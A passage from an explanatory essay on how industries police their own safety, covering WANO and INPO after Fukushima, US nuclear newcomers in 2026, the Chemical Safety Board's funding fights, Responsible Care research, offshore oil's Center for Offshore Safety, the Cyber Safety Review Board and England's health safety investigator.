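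In May 1989, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Walter Marshall, who had run Britain's state electricity company, led the effort. WANO set up regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with an office in London to coordinate them. Members exchanged reports of events and sent experienced staff to review each other's plants.

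WANO adopted INPO's methods without most of the pressure behind them. At first, operators could choose whether to invite a review, and before 2011 WANO aimed to review each plant only about once every six years. Its members had no common regulator that might punish a company for ignoring advice, and no common insurer, as the American plants had in NEIL. Many were state enterprises whose directors answered to a government. An American chief executive with a poor INPO grade had to face his rivals every year, but WANO had much less influence over a ministry in another country.

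INPO and WANO remain unequal. Jeff Place of INPO told Gallier that INPO is "staffed and resourced differently", with 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry. INPO runs its programmes alongside WANO's Atlanta centre, which covers North American plants and some in Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. It also lends staff to WANO's offices in London and Paris, and has been helping WANO adopt a version of INPO's system for monitoring plants continuously between reviews.

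International politics can also disrupt the arrangement. Because of Russia's war in Ukraine, several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre, which suddenly had many more plants to look after. The war broke up the old regional grouping but not the shared interest in safety, since the utilities stayed in WANO.

### Fukushima, 2011

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The reactors that were running shut down as designed, and emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. It disabled most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment, which were in low parts of the buildings. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted down.

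Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the plant's owner, had designed the plant's defences for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that an earthquake of a kind government seismologists thought possible could send water as high as 15.7 metres. Executives asked for further study and built no new defences. TEPCO described the estimate to the regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

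TEPCO belonged to WANO, and in 2005 Japan's nuclear companies had founded a domestic institute modeled on INPO. But peer reviewers mostly examined how people ran and maintained a plant, and took its design as given because the national regulator had approved it. They could criticize how operators tested an emergency generator without considering whether a flood would submerge it.

In December 1999, a storm pushed water over the defences of the Blayais plant in France and flooded rooms containing safety equipment. The French operator strengthened its flood protection after this near miss. An international review comparing each plant's flood defences with the latest science might have led TEPCO to do the same. It might also have failed, because TEPCO already had a frightening calculation of its own, could have withheld it from the reviewers, and did not have to follow their advice.

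Japan's regulator should have been the safeguard, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In the CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency*, Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the American NRC, told Nilsen that collusion between government and company had allowed "self-inspections" to overlook safety problems. At Peach Bottom, a strong regulator had made up for weak private pressure, but TEPCO faced neither a strong regulator nor private pressure.

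In October 2011, WANO's members agreed to extend reviews to emergency preparedness, severe accident handling, used fuel storage and some aspects of design. They also decided to review plants every four years instead of six and to examine the companies' head offices. Japanese utilities replaced their institute in 2012 with a stronger one, the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, and the government created a regulator outside the ministry. In the United States, INPO had plants check their emergency equipment within weeks. The NRC's 2012 orders required, among other things, portable equipment to keep reactors cool after a complete loss of power.

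WANO still cannot make an operator build a higher wall, but its reviewers can now ask about the wall. An operator whose peers have asked will find it harder to claim that nobody raised the issue.

### The newcomers of 2026

The next companies to run American reactors may not be utilities, and they may not join INPO. The Department of Energy has been running a pilot programme for new reactor designs, and President Trump set a target of sustaining nuclear reactions by July 4, 2026. In April, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in the pilot, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The supplier programme's 11 participants also included established manufacturers such as Westinghouse. Joining it is a looser commitment than the INPO membership that operating companies hold.

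Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo Atomics, said that adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors raised questions, and that it was too early to commit to INPO before the NRC had settled how it would oversee commercial microreactors. In the meantime, he said, Aalo would use best practices from INPO and elsewhere. Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but made no commitment, while Oklo hoped to enter the supplier programme as early as 2026. Scott Morris, a former NRC official who now advises the industry, thought newcomers tended to see INPO as red tape because they had not experienced its benefits. Place acknowledged to Gallier that developers also had designs to protect from competitors.

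These are reasonable objections from a company that has never operated a reactor. INPO built its methods around large plants with hundreds of employees, and a 20-person evaluation team might outnumber the crew of a microreactor. But INPO's main contribution is checking whether companies follow its advice, and a developer can use the published advice without letting anyone check.

Place replied partly on commercial grounds, saying that recovering from even a simple scram costs a plant roughly $10 million, so a company saves money by learning to avoid them. INPO had also signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies, begun talks with five others and invited newcomers to a committee that could help adapt its services. It already works with a reactor at Shidao Bay in China that is cooled by gas instead of water. Place's larger argument rested on the shared danger that had held the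 utilities together since 1979.

On July 21, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). But TerraPower is not one of the nine pilot companies and was already in the supplier programme. It is building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming under an NRC construction permit and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. Meanwhile, five new reactor designs achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction between June and early November, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

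The NRC was planning to inspect existing plants less. Under a staff proposal that Nilsen described, annual inspection hours would fall by 40 percent overall, with cuts of 56 percent for emergency preparedness, 48 percent for security, 38 percent for radiation protection and 30 percent for reactor safety. Resident inspectors would stay. NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve the changes partly in response to an executive order requiring the agency to "reduce unnecessary burdens". In May the head of NEI said the changes would cut baseline inspections by 40 percent, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026).

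NRC officials argued that these inspections seldom found much, because companies had taken control of the problems themselves. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, has also defended the reduction by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh himself went to INPO on loan from a utility in June 2024, as Nuclear News reported. At an NRC conference in March he promised to apply INPO's principles of continuous improvement within the agency, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

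The record partly supports him. Plants perform far better than in the 1980s, and inspecting a programme that works wastes an inspector's time. But few findings can also mean that inspectors are looking in the wrong place, as they were at Davis-Besse. One NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident. And if the regulator inspects less because INPO is effective, the regulator may weaken one of the reasons companies listen to INPO.

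That reason is even weaker for the pilot companies. They can build and run their first reactors under Energy Department authorisation instead of an NRC licence, and Place said in January that INPO had not decided what role it would play there. The NRC's training rule, which gives INPO's accreditation legal force, will apply to many of them only when they seek a commercial licence.

Nuclear companies nonetheless have a real interest in each other's safety. The Fukushima accident in Japan helped bring about Germany's exit from nuclear power. An accident at a small reactor might release much less radiation, but it could still turn the public and politicians against every nuclear company.

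Companies do not share the danger equally, however. A utility with a dozen reactors could lose billions of dollars because of a startup's mistake, while the startup has far less to lose from a mistake at the utility. The startup may also go bankrupt before any accident happens if it misses a deadline or runs out of money. In 1979 the utilities all owned or were building expensive plants, and they had just watched one of their own wreck a reactor. A founder who knows the accident only as history may understand the argument and still decide to spend the money on getting a reactor running.

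Established companies therefore have more reason to want the newcomers in INPO than the newcomers have to join. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge, which may give the newcomers more reason to join. Customers and the NRC may do the same once the newcomers want to sell electricity. TerraPower joined INPO after it began building a commercial plant, while it was preparing to ask the NRC for permission to run it.

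## From 1984: the Chemical Safety Board and Responsible Care

On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The reaction heated the tank until a relief valve opened, and a cloud of gas spread through the crowded neighbourhoods around the plant. Managers had shut down the refrigeration that might have slowed the reaction, and the tower meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service. About 3,800 people died almost at once, by the official count, and later estimates of the total exceed 15,000.

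As with the reactor accidents, someone had warned of the danger beforehand. Three months before the Bhopal leak, a Union Carbide safety team reported that a runaway reaction could occur in tanks of the same chemical at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, but the company did not pass the warning to Bhopal. In August 1985 a leak of a different chemical at the Institute plant sent about 135 people to hospital, which made it hard for Americans to treat Bhopal as a foreign problem.

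Congress responded in 1986 with a right-to-know law that made companies publish how much of each toxic chemical they released. The American chemical industry adopted a code of conduct, Responsible Care, in 1988. In 1990 Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (usually called the Chemical Safety Board, or CSB). This gave the industry both a government investigator, like aviation's, and a system of self-regulation, like nuclear power's.

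### Seven years on paper

Bhopal was only a distant cause of the Chemical Safety Board. Explosions at two Texas chemical plants killed 23 people in October 1989 and 17 in July 1990, while Congress was rewriting the Clean Air Act. Supporters added a provision creating the board to the resulting amendments, a large bill that dealt mainly with smog, acid rain and routine toxic pollution and was likely to pass anyway.

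In 1995 the Clinton administration, looking for savings, decided not to fund the board and gave its work to two regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules. The two agencies investigated some accidents together, including an explosion that killed five workers at Napp Technologies in New Jersey that year. But unions, environmental groups and some senators kept pressing for an independent investigator. Congress provided $4 million for fiscal 1998, and the board opened in January 1998, more than 13 years after Bhopal.

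### A much smaller NTSB

Congress modelled the board on the NTSB and gave it similar powers and limits. It can enter a plant and subpoena documents and witnesses, but it cannot issue regulations or fines, and lawyers cannot use its conclusions in a suit for damages.

| | Chemical Safety Board | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board | 5, of which 2 are filled | 5 |
| Staff | Fewer than 50 | 416 (September 2025) |
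| Annual funding | $14 million | Roughly $140 million |
| When companies must report an accident | Within eight hours, since 2020 | Immediately |
| Time regulators have to answer a recommendation | 180 days | 90 days |

The CSB resembles the NTSB less in practice. It lacks the NTSB's priority over other federal agencies at an accident site and has to negotiate with them. After a fertilizer depot exploded in West, Texas, in 2013 and killed 15 people, federal arson investigators controlled the site for weeks, and the board complained that they had disturbed evidence it needed. The board also has no party system, so it avoids that system's conflicts of interest but has to find or hire the expertise itself.

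For most of its history, the board could not be sure of hearing about accidents. The 1990 act required it to write a rule making companies report them, but the board did not write one until 2020, after a federal judge ordered it to. Before then, it relied largely on news reports and on calls that companies made to other agencies. Companies now report roughly 100 serious accidents a year, and the board fully investigates only a handful.

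### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that makes components for high-octane petrol. They pumped liquid into a 170-foot tower for about three hours without drawing any off. The gauge could measure only about the bottom ten feet and wrongly showed the level falling. One high-level alarm failed to sound. By early afternoon the liquid was more than 150 feet deep.

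It then overflowed into a pipe and forced open the relief valves, which led to a drum with a chimney open to the air. Petrol-like liquid shot out of the chimney and formed a cloud of vapour. The engine of an idling truck probably ignited the cloud, which exploded. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some of them about 120 feet from the drum. They had nothing to do with the restart, and nobody had warned them about it.

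The board asked why the operators had departed from the start-up procedure and why that mistake was so deadly, rather than simply blaming them for it. It found that crews regularly overfilled the tower during start-ups because they feared that a low level would damage equipment. Operators had been working 12-hour shifts for weeks. Managers had cut maintenance and training, and had passed up several chances to replace the old drum with a flare, which burns escaping vapour safely. The refinery had released flammable vapour from the same drum in earlier incidents without a disaster.

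BP's own figures had helped to hide all this. The company tracked injuries such as falls and cuts, which were declining. A refinery can have few such injuries while its pressure vessels and alarms deteriorate, because the two have different causes.

The board made its first urgent recommendation in August 2005, before its final report came out in March 2007. It asked BP to appoint an independent panel on safety at all five of its American refineries. BP appointed a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker, which found similar weaknesses at the other four refineries. The board also asked the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, for new guidance on trailers. In 2007 the institute published a standard for keeping temporary buildings away from dangerous equipment. It later issued standards on worker fatigue and on measuring the warning signs of a major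 accident.

The investigation also changed the regulator's behaviour. OSHA had a demanding type of inspection for plants with dangerous processes, but the board found that OSHA had done only nine in the targeted industries in a decade, and none at a refinery. In 2007 OSHA began a national programme of refinery inspections.

The trailer standard is the clearest success, because moving people away from a possible explosion protects them whatever causes it. Large refinery explosions are too rare for anyone to show that the other changes worked. In 2010 an explosion at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killed seven workers, but one later accident does not show that the reforms failed.

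### A thousand recommendations

The board has issued more than 1,000 safety recommendations since 1998, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. It has closed more than four-fifths of them, usually because the recipient took acceptable action. Companies tend to adopt the board's advice even though the board cannot compel them to, according to TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet. The board makes recommendations to many kinds of recipients, including trade associations and state governments. Some of its most important recommendations go to OSHA and the EPA, and those are often the hardest to close.

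Combustible dust is an example. Fine particles of sugar, flour, plastic or metal can explode when they hang in the air. In 2006 the board reported that 281 dust fires and explosions had killed 119 people in American industry between 1980 and 2005, and it asked OSHA to write a national standard. Fifteen months later, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery near Savannah, Georgia, killing 14. OSHA started work on a standard in 2009 and dropped it in 2017.

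OSHA takes years to write a rule, so even if it had started immediately in 2006, it would probably not have saved the workers in Georgia. But by 2017 the agency no longer had that excuse. The board's closure rate, like the NTSB's, counts this recommendation the same as any other, even though it would have applied to thousands of workplaces.

The board has had a similar problem with equipment that lets workers shut off a leak remotely. It has linked the lack of this equipment to three chemical disasters in 2019. When it repeated its warning in November 2026, its recommendations to the EPA and OSHA had been open for more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

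### Backlogs and quarrels

The 1990 act requires the board to investigate far more accidents than it has staff to examine, a gap GAO criticised in 2008. An investigation typically takes six months to a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*, but the board has let some run for many years. Other plant owners with the same faulty equipment may have waited that long for a warning. Steve Owens inherited 17 overdue investigations when he became the board's head in 2022, and the board cleared them over the next year and a half.

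The board's leaders caused some of the delay by fighting each other. The act gives the chair executive power and the members as a group authority over policy, but it does not clearly separate the two. The first chair fell out with his colleagues within two years of the board's opening, and in 2000 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion on how they should divide their powers.

The worst period came under Rafael Moure-Eraso, who became chair in 2010. Experienced investigators left. The EPA's inspector general, who also oversees the board, found that the board's leaders had used private email accounts for official business. In 2014 the House oversight committee's Republican staff accused them of retaliating against whistleblowers. At a late-night meeting in January 2015, the board voted 2 to 1 to give the chair more control and to abandon three old investigations. Members of both parties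 called for Moure-Eraso to go, and he resigned that March.

Vacancies then became a bigger problem than quarrels. By May 2020 only one of the five seats was filled, according to Safety+Health's *EPA OIG report examines short-staffed Chemical Safety Board’s management challenges*. The sole member, Katherine Lemos, carried on as what the trade press called a "quorum of one". Two more members joined, disagreed with her about how she ran the agency, and stayed after she resigned in 2022. The board has not had all five members since 2011.

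The CSB is so small that a dispute between three people, or the departure of a few investigators, can hold up much of its work. An investigative agency with several hundred employees can keep working despite a bad chair or a vacant board seat.

### Six attempts to close it

President Trump has proposed eliminating the board's funding in six budgets since 2017. The fiscal 2026 plan went furthest: the board would get $0 and start shutting down before fiscal 2025 ended, using its $844,145 emergency fund to cover the cost, according to Mondaq's *President's FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC*. Congress refused, though the House committee that handles the board's budget wanted to cut it to about $8.2 million, while its Senate counterpart wanted to keep it at $14.4 million. In January 2026 both chambers passed a bill by large majorities that gave the board $14 million,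 and the president signed it.

According to Control's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025), the administration argues that the board duplicates work the EPA and OSHA can already do. It also thinks the job belongs in an agency that can issue regulations. The work does overlap, since several agencies usually investigate the same accident, and a company may have to answer similar questions from each.

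Defenders of the board reply that these agencies investigate for a different purpose. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, told WTOP News in *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026) that regulators mainly determine whether a company broke existing rules, while the board can look at causes the rules don't cover, such as fatigue and poor maintenance. The board's own research supports him. In 2002 it examined 167 serious accidents involving chemicals that react dangerously, and more than half involved substances that the two agencies' accident-prevention rules did not cover.

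The regulators could set up a unit to look for such causes, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island. But the unit would have to criticise its own agency. In its Texas City report, the board blamed OSHA for neglecting refinery inspections, and in 2026 it called the EPA's plan to loosen its accident-prevention rules "a significant step backwards". An EPA office would have found that hard to publish. The board's defenders have the better argument, although it would be stronger if the board produced reports faster and regulators acted on more of them.

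In April 2026 the White House again requested $0 for the CSB, to "streamline functions across government", according to the board's *Budget Request FY 2027*. A House subcommittee again proposed $8.2 million. On May 26, a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The board opened an investigation within a day, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. Eight days after the disaster, the full House committee approved $14 million, as KIRO 7 reported in *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The timing suggests that the deaths helped to save the board's budget.

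### The board in December 2026

A president's budget is a request, and only Congress can repeal the statute that created the board. So in December 2026 the board still legally exists, and its staff are still investigating accidents. A stopgap law continues its current funding until December 11. In mid-November the law firm Steptoe wrote in its newsletter, *The Topline* (2026), that another short extension was most likely. That would leave the full-year budget to Democrats, who won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January.

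The shortage of members is more urgent. Only Owens and Sylvia Johnson are left. Under CSB's *Internal Governance*, a rule it issued in November 2025, two members are a quorum when only two are in office, although some news reports say the board lacks a quorum. The board can act only when both members agree.

In May 2026 the inspector general warned that if one of the board's two members left, the other could not approve investigation reports or recommendations, according to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026). The board changed its rules the next month. Under CSB's *Board Order 028* (2026), a single member can approve both but cannot lay off staff or reorganise the agency, which would stop a lone appointee from dismantling the board.

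However, both members' terms end in February 2027. If the Senate confirms nobody before then, the board may have no members. The order allows the chair to delegate many tasks to employees, but not the approval of reports or recommendations. Investigators could probably keep collecting evidence at Longview and elsewhere, but nobody could approve their findings. The president could stop much of the board's work by leaving its seats empty, even if Congress keeps funding the board.

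### Responsible Care

Chemical companies have mostly wanted the board to survive. When it was down to one member, Chris Jahn, head of the American Chemistry Council, called for the empty seats to be filled (Federal News Network, *Agency focused on chemical safety is short on members*). The council is the companies' trade association and runs Responsible Care.

Canadian chemical companies devised Responsible Care in 1985, and the American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it three years later. After Bhopal the public distrusted the whole industry, and a careful company could do little about it alone. The association therefore made the programme a condition of membership. Members promised to follow principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing accidents, reducing pollution and talking to neighbours.

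The founders of Responsible Care had much the same motive as the utilities that created INPO, but in its first decade the programme had few of INPO's checks. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, which published only totals for the industry. No outside team had to inspect the plants, no insurer read the results, and the association did not expel companies that fell behind. Even so, Joseph Rees, who had studied INPO, thought in the 1990s that a similar community might be forming among chemical companies, whose executives met in regional groups to compare their progress.

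### What King and Lenox found

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the public inventory of toxic releases that Congress had created after Bhopal, which covered both members and non-members. Their sample included about 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996.

King and Lenox first weighted each release by its toxicity, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. Large plants also emit more than small ones, so they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and type of industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount. They combined the results for each company's plants into a company score. They could then examine which companies joined and whether members' scores improved faster than those of other companies.

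Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were large companies and those with well-known names. Emissions fell across the industry, but the evidence indicated that members improved more slowly than non-members.

This result is worse than it first appears. Dirty plants often have cheap ways of cutting pollution that clean plants have already used, so members should have improved faster even without a programme. But companies report their own releases, and if Responsible Care made members count them more thoroughly, their figures would have fallen more slowly than their actual pollution. The study also measured routine emissions rather than accidents, which were the reason for the programme.

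### Why poor performers join

King and Lenox attribute the result to the lack of sanctions. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from a respected label, and if nobody checks its work, the label costs little more than the membership dues. A company with a good record gains less, because customers and neighbours cannot tell it from other members. The programme therefore attracts companies that want to look better without changing. Economists call this adverse selection. It gets worse as each poor performer that joins makes the label less valuable to the rest.

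Members may also make less effort after joining. Each company pays for its own improvements, but the whole industry benefits from the better reputation, including companies that do nothing. Supporters of self-regulation had hoped that peer pressure and shared values would prevent this.

In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade associations' programmes. The forest and paper industry's programme, which had expelled companies for failing to comply, tended to attract cleaner companies, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion caused this difference, since the industries differ in many other ways. But the comparison fits the theory and suggests that a credible threat of expulsion also affects which companies apply.

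### Certification and accidents

The association tightened the programme in the 2000s. It required members to have an independent auditor certify their management systems every three years and to publicly report measures of their performance. These changes address much of what King and Lenox criticised, because a company can no longer simply declare that it complies.

Certification is limited because the company chooses and pays the auditor, who visits headquarters and a sample of plants. The auditor also certifies that the company has a safety management system, not that its plants are safe. BP had extensive safety procedures at Texas City before the explosion there. INPO's teams, by contrast, judge how plant staff do their work.

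The best-known later studies cover the years before certification, so they do not show whether it helped. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used data from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. They used a different method from King and Lenox, and their finding is more damaging to the programme.

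The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69 percent. Such a large effect calls for caution, because accidents are uncommon and the estimate depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't.

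Both results could be correct. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, and cutting it costs money. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and frightens its investors, so managers have reasons to prevent one that don't depend on the association. A voluntary code can help such managers by giving them steps to follow, but it has much less influence on a company that saves money by ignoring it.

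## From 2010: copies in offshore oil, computer security and health care

On April 20, 2010, gas burst from an oil well that the rig *Deepwater Horizon* had just drilled for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The gas exploded, killing 11 people, and oil poured into the Gulf for 87 days. Four months earlier, gas had entered a well beneath a rig in the North Sea. Transocean owned both rigs, and both crews had been replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater after a test seemed to show that the well was sealed. The North Sea crew closed their well in time. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but they never reached the crew in the Gulf, according to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster.

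The nuclear industry had failed in much the same way before Three Mile Island, and the commission studied what the industry did after the accident. In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, the commission urged oil companies to found a safety institute based on INPO's principles. Governments also copied aviation's accident investigators. The United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, often called the NTSB of computer security, and England created a health care investigator modeled on Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

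### An INPO for oil

Such an institute could have studied the 79 accidents from 1996 to 2009 in which companies in the Gulf reported losing control of a well. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate of offshore workers per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the difference to safety culture and regulation, not to the nature of the work.

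It thought oil companies had the same motive as the nuclear utilities, because one company's blowout had led the government to halt deepwater drilling by all of them. The government also managed the public's oil and could make membership of a safety institute a condition of drilling for it.

But the commission saw several reasons why the nuclear model might not work for offshore oil. INPO inspected 66 fixed sites with a few known designs, while oil companies kept moving to new places and using new equipment. The companies ranged from multinationals to small independents and were less cohesive than the utilities. They also feared that cooperating on safety might expose them to antitrust claims, and that inspectors might reveal their technology to competitors. Rex Tillerson, the head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that "safety is not proprietary", but he too seemed to doubt that every part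 of INPO's model would suit his industry.

Some of these obstacles were smaller than they looked. The commission noted that nuclear companies had also been fragmented before 1979, and that there were about as many exploratory rigs offshore as nuclear sites. Trade secrets were a more serious problem, because most utilities, unlike oil companies, did not compete with each other when they founded INPO.

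Insurance may have mattered more than any of these. NEIL, the utilities' mutual insurer, charges a plant less if INPO gives it a good grade. The oil industry had no equivalent. The largest companies could pay for their own accidents, and federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million. The cap did not cover clean-up costs or apply in cases such as gross negligence, but it still shifted part of the risk to other people. The commission treated the cap as a separate problem, but the cap also gave companies less reason to police each other.

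The commission was more optimistic about self-regulation than the evidence supported. It wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted the NRC to close Peach Bottom, but the NRC had acted after outside engineers reported that operators were sleeping. It also credited peer pressure for Responsible Care's success, although King and Lenox had questioned that success a decade earlier.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

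The commission considered it essential that the institute operate separately from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association. API wrote technical standards that the Interior Department often adopted as regulations, and it also lobbied against regulation. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet.

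The oil industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 and put it inside the American Petroleum Institute (API). API was still running it more than ten years later, according to *Safety first, safety always* (Winter, 2022), an article by an API employee.

The centre works mainly through audits. Since the disaster, federal rules have required each offshore operator to have a safety and environmental management system, which is a formal programme for identifying hazards, training workers, controlling changes and investigating incidents. API had resisted this requirement for years. The centre supplies audit methods, collects incident data from its members and certifies companies that pass. It also accredits the firms that carry out the audits, according to API's *Advancing Safety and Sustainability Offshore Through COS*.

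That last job gives the centre an official role. Under a rule that took effect in June 2015, an accredited outside auditor must lead every required audit. Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates* reported that the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, had approved the centre as the first body that could accredit auditors, and at the time the only one. The operator sends the audit results to the bureau, which holds the operator responsible for fixing the problems. API wrote the standard on which the federal rule was based and also ran the body that could accredit the auditors.

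The oil industry copied INPO's idea of a shared organisation with shared methods but left out most of what gave INPO influence. An oil company hires its own auditor, whereas INPO chooses the team. When INPO's president reveals the grades to the chief executives, the head of a plant graded 4 has to explain it on the spot, and a certificate from the centre puts no such pressure on an executive. The government also did not make membership a condition of drilling.

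Outside experts have criticised both the audits and the centre's position. Before the rule took effect, the National Research Council objected to compulsory third-party audits, according to *To ensure safety of offshore drilling and production, government should modify oversight* (2012). The council preferred a truly independent team inside the company. Such a team would know the operation better and could keep using what it learned, though its members would still depend on the company for their careers.

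In 2016 the National Academies called on the industry to establish an independent safety organisation with no advocacy role, as the commission had five years earlier. Charlie Williams, the centre's director, replied in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016) that the centre had already introduced several of the programmes the Academies wanted, that its members accounted for much of the spending and work offshore, and that other companies could use its tools. He made a fair case that the centre was useful, but did not answer the objection to API's control.

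A later expert committee found real progress since 2010, according to World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking*. As examples, the committee listed the centre, a regulator devoted to safety, mandatory management systems, better equipment for sealing a blown-out well, and SafeOCS, a federal programme that collects reports of near misses and equipment failures. But it found that the industry did not yet measure safety well enough to calculate its overall risk. Without better measurements, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the centre.

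### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Computer scientists had wanted an NTSB for their field since the 1990s. In December 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had entered federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. In response, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create a review board, which began work in 2022.

Like the NTSB, the board investigated major incidents without assigning legal liability and published its findings and recommendations. But its members served part-time while keeping their regular jobs as senior federal officials or private experts, some at companies such as Google and Verizon. The NTSB keeps industry experts out of its analysis, but at the cyber board they helped decide the conclusions. The department had to replace the deputy chair, a Google executive, for the review of Microsoft, one of Google's main competitors.

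The board also had no power to subpoena evidence, so a company could refuse to answer. In 2023 the department asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it a limited subpoena power, but Congress did not pass the proposal. The board could not freely choose its cases either. Biden ordered it to start with SolarWinds, but the department gave it a different subject, and the board never reviewed the attack that had led to its creation.

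The board completed three reviews, listed in Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*. In 2022 it examined a flaw in Log4j, free software built into many other programs, and warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. In 2023 it examined Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers and had broken into large companies with simple tricks, such as taking over employees' phone numbers to receive their login codes. The board urged companies to stop relying on codes sent by text message.

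The third report, in 2024, had the greatest effect. In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including those of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador in Beijing. They had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired. With it, they could forge the tokens that show a user has already logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but because of another flaw it also worked on business and government agency accounts. In June, the State Department discovered the break-in because it paid extra for detailed activity logs and had written its own alert.

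The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that the company had left a misleading explanation uncorrected. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the hackers had probably taken the key from a file saved after a system crash. It later realised that it had no evidence that such a file had contained the key, but corrected the announcement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

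That June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The board got these results without a subpoena, but Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government and would have found it awkward to refuse to cooperate. A company with no federal contracts might have cooperated less.

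On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the cyber board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a group linked to China that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, wrote that the department was eliminating "the misuse of resources" and focusing on national security.

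In Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, Brian Harrell, a department official in Trump's first term, called such dismissals common in a new administration. But a former adviser to the department said in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the dismissals contradicted the way the department had previously run its committees. Even if Harrell was right about ordinary advisers, the board's members were in the middle of an investigation. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, called their removal "a massive gift to the Chinese spies".

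The department invited the dismissed members to reapply but appointed no new board that year, and the Salt Typhoon review stopped. The secretary could revive the board with a single decision and later dismiss it just as easily. Bills now in Congress would create a new board for cyber and AI incidents by statute.

### England's health care investigators

The English body grew out of a parliamentary inquiry in 2015. Bernard Jenkin, the Conservative MP who led it, wanted the National Health Service (NHS) to investigate harm to patients the way aviation investigators examine crashes. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch opened in 2017, and its first head, Keith Conradi, had run the Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

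The new branch copied air accident investigators' practice of looking for causes without assigning blame, but at first it lacked their independence. It was part of an NHS organisation and had no statute of its own to protect what witnesses told it. A 2022 act turned it into a separate public body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which opened on October 1, 2023.

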